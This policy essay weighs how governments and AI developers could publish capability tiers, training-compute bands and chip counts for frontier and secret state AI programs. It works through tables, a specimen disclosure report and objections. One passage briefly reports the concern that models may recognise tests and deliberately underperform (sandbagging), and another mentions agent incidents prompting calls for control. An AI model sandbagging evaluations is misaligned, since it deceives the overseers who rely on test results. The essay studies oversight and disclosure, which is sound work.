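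OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers for each area of risk, such as biological weapons or hacking. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

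Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as used in 2025, matched capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of safeguards. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the decision. Both companies define their own tiers, run or commission most of the tests and assign their own grades.

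#### How to read a published tier

Companies can't always tell which tier a model belongs in. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for them, but it couldn't rule this out. Its tests did rule out the need for ASL-4. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In both cases the tier was better evidence that the model lacked the abilities of the tier above than that it had those of its own tier.

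That works somewhat like an upper limit, which is useful to anyone mainly worried about the worst case. It also means outsiders can't treat a model's move into a higher tier as proof that it has gained an ability, because the company may just have become less sure of its tests.

Each tier also covers a wide range of capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4. The newer model was considerably more capable, but both came with ASL-3 safeguards, so someone who looked only at the tier would have seen no progress. But companies usually publish detailed test results alongside the tier, so outsiders rarely have to rely on the tier alone.

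Both companies' tiers grade a model's abilities but not how reliably it follows instructions, which people also want to know. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents in September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "make sure that they get their advanced models under control", Cornelißen reported. Outsiders could not have learned from a tier for biology or hacking how likely such incidents were.

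#### Models that companies haven't released

Companies normally publish a tier when they release a model. Until then, outsiders may not know the model exists, and they can't tell from the published tiers how far ahead a company's best internal model is. It could be in the same tier as the latest public model or in a higher one.

European law closes only part of this gap. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the AI Office may hear of a model long before its release. But the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by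 the Dutch law firm AKD, adds that the rules don't apply to some purely internal uses, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for its own research might therefore never have to fill in the form.

California's law goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so only state officials can learn anything from them about unreleased models.

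### What governments publish about classified AI

No government is known to publish the training compute, chip count or capability tier of a classified AI model, even as a range. The laws described above don't require it, since the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The closest U.S. equivalent is the inventory of AI uses that most federal agencies publish each year. It describes what the agencies use AI for but not how large the systems are. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses.

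Intelligence spending is a partial exception to the secrecy. By law, ODNI publishes the total national intelligence budget every year as an exact figure, without breaking it down by agency or program. The total includes any AI spending under that budget, but readers can't separate it from the cost of satellites and staff.

The classified benchmarking process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could produce a new kind of disclosure, in which the public learns that a system is above a threshold without learning what the threshold is. This would happen if officials used the process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and then named one. The EU has published its threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but the public may not know which models have crossed it.

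## Ranges for a secret state AI program

No government has published a range for a classified AI model, so there are no cases that show whether doing so helps or hurts. But part of a range's effect can be calculated, and the result depends on how fast the hidden figure grows.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six for that factor. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 each year.

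Capability has grown fastest of all on one widely used measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold rise in a year.

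A quantity that grows g-fold a year crosses an order-of-magnitude band in 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years, and a one-year delay hides a factor of g:

| Quantity | Growth a year | Time to cross a tenfold band | Out of date after one year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, low estimate | 4 times | 1.7 years | a factor of 4 |
| Training compute, central estimate | 5 times | 1.4 years | a factor of 5 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | a factor of 2.5 |
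| Time horizon | 10 times | 1 year | a factor of 10 |

Delay therefore distorts a state AI program's figures much more than it distorts surveillance figures. A count of NSLs published a year late is usually still roughly right. If a state program grows as fast as the industry, its compute figure will be five times too low after a year. Under the annual format in the US surveillance law, where figures appear one to two years after the demands they cover, the compute figure would be up to 25 times too low.

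Growth in training compute may slow. Companies have been training each model for longer, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that this has multiplied training compute by about 1.4 a year. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that leading developers should reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a program would take 1.8 years to cross a band.

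### Training compute

Powers of ten are the natural boundaries for compute bands, and two of them are already legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. If the state reported a band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the public would know that it was training models at a scale where a private company would have legal duties. Legislators could then ask whether the state's models go through tests similar to those for private models.

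The entry would also show roughly how the program compares with industry. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in its summary of findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably used more, though few companies publish their training compute. A state program in the band below 10^25 FLOP would be far behind, and one at 10^27 to 10^28 would probably be among the leaders.

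Rivals would learn more from the size of a program's largest training run than from its chip count. They can estimate the number of chips from a data center's roof area, power lines and suppliers, but they can't see from outside whether those chips spent the spring on one large run or 500 small ones. If the program hid nearly everything else, an order-of-magnitude band would probably be far narrower than any outside estimate. The lower edge of the band would matter most, because it would show that the program had completed at least one run of that size.

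#### One run, all experiments or everything

The band also depends on which operations the program counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Running finished models also uses compute.

Imagine a program with 180,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual reference chip. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the program achieves 40 percent of that all year. It puts 60,000 chips on one training run for 90 days and divides the rest of the time between experiments and finished models:

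| What the program counts | Operations in the year | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest training run | 1.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| All training runs and experiments | 1.2 × 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| Everything, including running finished models | 2.3 × 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 |

The same program could truthfully publish either of two bands, depending on whether it counts only its largest training run or all its computing, so a figure without a definition is nearly useless. The figure for the largest run can be compared with legal thresholds and with estimates for companies. The total reveals little beyond the number of chips, since it is roughly that number multiplied by time.

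Even for a single training run, sources differ on which compute to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They argue that the later stages usually used around 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. The EU's AI Act also counts the later stages and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

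Their figures are more than two years old, and developers have since put much more compute into training models by trial and error after pre-training. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Because a factor of 20 is more than a whole band, a program that counted only pre-training could improve its models by that much and still publish the same entry. The European definition is therefore better for a public report.

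Better algorithms also make the figure less informative, though more slowly. They get the same ability from fewer operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2028 should produce a more capable model than the same run did in 2025. Some dangerous models never need much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists narrow low-compute models, such as specialized military AI, among the limits of any compute-based policy. A secret state program seems more likely than a chatbot company to build that kind of model. A low band would usefully show that the program was not training a giant general-purpose model, but the program could still be dangerous.

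### Chip count

With 180,000 chips, the imaginary program could publish an order-of-magnitude band or a half-order band, in which the top is about 3.2 times the bottom. The third row of the table gives an outsider's estimate from electricity use:

| Source | Range | Top ÷ bottom | Best single guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-of-magnitude band | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10 | 316,000 |
| Half-order band | 100,000 to 316,000 | 3.2 | 178,000 |
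| Outside estimate from power use | 125,000 to 250,000 | 2 | 177,000 |

(The guess from the half-order band is so good only because 180,000 happens to lie near the band's geometric midpoint. For another count it could be off by a factor of almost 1.8.)

The outside estimate assumes an analyst has found the site and can tell from its substation and cooling equipment that it draws 200 to 300 megawatts. If an H100 with its share of the other equipment needs between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the site holds between 125,000 and 250,000 H100s. Both official bands contain that whole range, so a rival with this estimate would learn nothing new from either band.

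The rival's job is harder if it doesn't know which chips the program bought. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. That is roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the imaginary site could hold the equivalent of 300,000 to 450,000 H100s. The rival would still learn nothing from the order-of-magnitude band. The half-order band would rule out nearly all of that higher range and so reveal that the program was running mostly on older chips. A government worried about its chip supply might want to hide that, which is a reason to prefer the wider band.

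The public would mainly gain official confirmation. Analysts may have published a better number years earlier, but a ministry can decline to discuss an analyst's estimate, and a legislator can't easily hold a hearing about a building that officially does something else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, the wide band implies $3 billion to $30 billion of chips, enough for a legislator to ask which budget paid for them. The band would also show that the program had less computing power than the largest known commercial site.

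Confirmation also has some value to a rival, since it removes doubt about whether the site is what it seems. Outside estimates work badly when a program has no conspicuous site. If the program used a few thousand chips in each of 40 ordinary data centers, satellite photographs would reveal very little, and even an order-of-magnitude band could give a rival useful new information.

*Security by obscurity*, the practice of relying on hidden details as the main defense, has a poor reputation among computer scientists. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. A program that would be in danger if rivals knew its size to within a factor of ten has a similar weakness, because they may find out anyway. The comparison is limited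 because Kerckhoffs was writing about the design of a system, and no better design will stop a rival from using a chip count to plan its own purchases.

#### Mixed, rented and divided chips

Suppose now that the program has 100,000 H100s and 80,000 newer chips, each worth three H100s. It still has 180,000 chips, but their computing power equals that of 340,000 H100s. On the half-order scale, the chip count falls in the band from 100,000 to 316,000 and the computing power in the band from 316,000 to 1,000,000. The computing power is more informative, but a program can't publish it without a fixed table for converting newer chips to H100s. Different tables can be reasonable because newer chips are especially fast at certain kinds of arithmetic.

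Ownership, like the number of boxes, is a poor guide to how much computing a program uses. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A state program could rent all its chips and truthfully report that it owned none. If the owner and the tenant both reported the same chips, adding their figures would count those chips twice.

A government could also split the program into two projects with 90,000 chips each, and both would report 10,000 to 100,000. A reader who added the geometric midpoints of the two bands would get about 63,000, roughly a third of the true total. Counting every chip the program uses, whoever owns it and whichever agency runs it, would fix this. Deciding whether two projects belong to the same program still takes judgment, for example when they share researchers but have separate budgets.

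Not every chip is used to train models, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this point about the world, and it probably applies to governments too. An intelligence agency might use most of its chips to translate intercepted calls with models that somebody else trained. Unlike a large chip count, which shows only what a program could do, a compute band for its largest training run describes something it did.

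### Capability tiers

People mostly care about compute and chips because they want to know what the program's AI can do. A capability tier would show this directly, but it is the hardest of the three figures to publish well.

Suppose the tiers used METR's time horizon, with edges at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which would put them in the tier from 10 to 100 hours. On the current trend, they would leave it in about seven months. A government that waited a year to publish would describe a program that had since moved up a tier, and citizens who read the report as current would feel safer than they should. A delay makes a compute figure less precise, but readers can correct for it if they know roughly how fast compute grows. They can correct a capability tier this way only if the trend holds inside the secret program, which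 they can't observe.

#### How firm a tier can be

Time horizons are measured less precisely than the sharp tier boundaries imply. In early March 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than ten times the bottom, which makes it wider than a tier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the test had too few very long tasks to separate the best models.

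Some of the uncertainty comes from the human task times used as a yardstick. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's position on it, which is a problem for a system of tiers that relies on those positions.

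Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

#### Who chooses the tests

A program could move up or down a tier by choosing different tasks to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with those that OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If each tier is ten times the one below it, that difference is about one and a half tiers. The figures can differ this much without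 either being wrong, because office work is messier than a test.

METR has added tasks that require judgment, and models do worse on them. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government could choose tasks like these to look harmless, or coding problems to get a bigger budget.

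The model itself can distort the result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that models may recognize a test and deliberately underperform, a behavior known as sandbagging. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.)

A recent dispute shows how much discretion this leaves. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which the company meets when its AI systems make overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an outside assessment of the company that it already had. That assessment, by METR, estimated the speed-up at roughly two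 times, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because the threshold lies inside the interval, someone has to decide whether to report it as met, and in a secret program that would normally be an official with a stake in the answer.

#### Whether disclosure provokes rivals

A published tier could reveal that one country is ahead. If a country announced that its secret model had reached a tier no public model had reached, its rivals would have a strong reason to spend more, cut back on safety testing or try to steal the model. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a state AGI project may face sabotage or threats of military action as it nears its goal, and a published tier would show everyone how near it was.

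Some people counter that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would change little. They add that a foreign intelligence service will probably find out anyway, and secrecy would then leave only the country's own citizens uninformed. They usually cite the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid its purpose from nearly all of Congress while Soviet spies reported on it from inside.

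Disclosure might even calm a rival. Military planners who know little about an opponent tend to plan for the worst. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap", and this fear helped to justify a large buildup before they learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. If American officials had believed it, an honest low figure from the Soviet Union could have saved both sides money.

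Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates depends largely on the tier published. A low tier calms people who believe it, and a high tier alarms them. A government free to choose would therefore publish when it was behind and stop when it moved ahead, much as Britain and France cut back their warhead disclosures when they wanted larger arsenals. Rivals would soon learn to take silence as a sign that the government was ahead. Only a rule that requires publication whether the government is ahead or behind can provide lasting reassurance, and it would sometimes force the government to publish an alarming tier.

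METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a little evidence about what information helps a competitor. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic apparently thought it more dangerous for a rival to learn how it was speeding up than to learn that it was. A state might judge this differently, since it fears attack as well as competition.

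### Proposals for state and allied projects

Several writers have planned for a national or allied AI project, and some of them say who should learn about its scale and abilities.

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought all AGI development into one project. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), "every time effective compute is scaled up by a certain amount", and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. She cites as precedents the testing rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which then called for new tests after twofold, sixfold and fourfold increases respectively.

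If raw compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about 5 months, quadruples in about 10 and rises sixfold in about 13. Effective compute grows faster, but a quarterly report would probably still come before most of these triggers. Hastings-Woodhouse would send the reports to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and internal teams for audit and risk monitoring, but not to the public.

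Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) would have AI projects share information with the public too. It argues that a small group with sole access to powerful AI could use it to seize a country, and that openness lets other people notice in time. It says projects should share what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using AI, for what, "and with how much compute". For military uses and AI research, trusted outsiders would get the information and "redacted versions should be made public".

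They accept that some of this information can't be public for national security reasons, but say it should still reach many of the project's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information was accurate and "that any redactions are appropriate". For a single centralized project, they add oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations. They don't propose any particular form of redaction, but reporting a band would be one way to redact a compute figure.

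*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) deals with scale less directly. It combines national regulation, one phase of which is "usage reports and data centre audits", with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Belfield also estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Nobody could hide a site that large, so by then it would be unclear how much an official band would add to satellite photographs.

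The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes an allied project modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. They would invest in return for equity and ban frontier training runs outside the project. One of his two main aims is to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Members could hardly enforce the ban without defining a frontier run, most likely in FLOP. As investors, they would presumably also expect to know how much computing power they had paid for.

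Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint AI "megaproject" and an international registry of AI chips, without endorsing either. They describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, but warn that reporting it can leak sensitive strategic information. Reporting it in wide bands partly reduces that risk.

### A specimen report

The following example report covers the program with 180,000 H100s and a largest run of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The program and its figures are imaginary, and no government has proposed this format.

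| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Date of publication | 1 July 2027 |
| Largest training run completed | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
| Computing capacity on 31 December | 100,000 to 1,000,000 H100 equivalents |
| Capability tier | Not published. Both intelligence committees of Congress received the test results within 30 days of each test. |
| Auditor's statement | The auditor saw the exact figures, and both bands are correct. The program removed nothing from this statement. |

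Both scales use order-of-magnitude bands, each with an upper limit. The lowest compute band covers everything below 10^25 FLOP and the lowest capacity band covers everything below 10,000, so both include zero.

The report has only two numerical categories, the largest training run and total capacity. It gives no breakdown by site, agency or chip type, because each extra figure would give readers more to subtract or combine. The largest run includes the stages after pre-training and any compute spent on artificial training data. Capacity includes all the chips the program uses, rented or owned, converted with a public table.

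The six-month delay applies to both figures. If growth is fivefold a year, a run that ended in December would be out of date by a factor of about 2.2 on publication day, and one that ended in January by a factor of about 11. The delay is a compromise between keeping this year's run from rivals and giving the public a figure that is still useful. Hall and colleagues describe a similar sequence in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes after a delay.

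The public report omits the tier because the tier is useful only while it is current, which is also when disclosing it is most dangerous. Legislators receive the tier promptly, and the public learns only that they have received it.

The auditor would answer to Congress and see everything. The auditor's statement would follow the terms of the Anthropic assessment, which gave METR the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. The program would also publish a cryptographic commitment to the exact figures each year, so a later auditor could tell if anyone had changed them.

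Finally, the band edges never move. When the program outgrows the top band, Congress adds another band with the same ratio above it. If the definition of a run or the conversion table changes, the program restates the previous year's figures on the new basis, so that readers don't mistake the new counting method for a change in the program. The auditor must publish corrections of past errors.

If the program's largest run grew fivefold each year and its capacity 2.5-fold, the next two reports would look like this:

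| Year | Largest run (secret) | Published band | Capacity (secret) | Published band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 | 180,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2027 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 | 450,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2028 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 | 1,125,000 | 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 |

#### Objections

In the table, the reports for 2026 and 2027 are identical, even though the program's largest run grew fivefold and its capacity more than doubled between those years. A reader trying to tell whether the program was accelerating would see no sign of it until the 2028 report came out in mid-2029. Half-order bands would have shown the growth in both figures a year earlier, but they would also have revealed more about the chips to rivals. A legislature that cares mainly about growth should choose the narrower bands, at least for compute.

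A second problem is that the report confirms that the program exists. For a program that nobody suspects, this would be a bigger disclosure than either number. Bands that include zero help only if the government publishes them even when it has nothing to report. Congress would have to start the reports before the program began, with entries in the lowest bands, and the first entry of 10^25 to 10^26 would still reveal the program. No choice of bands can prevent this, so a government that insists on hiding a large program's existence can't use this format and can at most report to legislators.

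The program could also keep its reported figures artificially low. It might stop a run just short of 10^26 operations, continue from the same model the following January and call it a new run. It might have a contractor do the largest run and describe the result as a purchase. The auditor can challenge these tricks only if the law defines a run as all the operations that went into the finished model.

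The public would therefore have to rely on the auditor, and critics could reasonably object that one arm of the state would be checking another. A cleared auditor who found a false band might not be free to explain what was wrong with it. METR could at least tell the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An auditor inside the classification system would need a legal right to disclose such redactions, and a president could still try to withhold access or remove the auditor. Allied inspectors would be harder to remove, but a government that already worries about publishing a tenfold range may not let them in.

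The hardest objection to answer is that the report gives exact rules for the two figures that matter less and withholds the tier, which people most want to know. A program could publish the same two bands for a model that writes weather reports and for one that designs weapons, and a citizen could not tell which it was. Publishing the tier would let the citizen tell them apart only if the tests were sound, recent and chosen by somebody outside the program. For now, even public models are hard to place within a factor of ten with current tests, so a published tier would be less informative than it seemed and could still alarm a rival.
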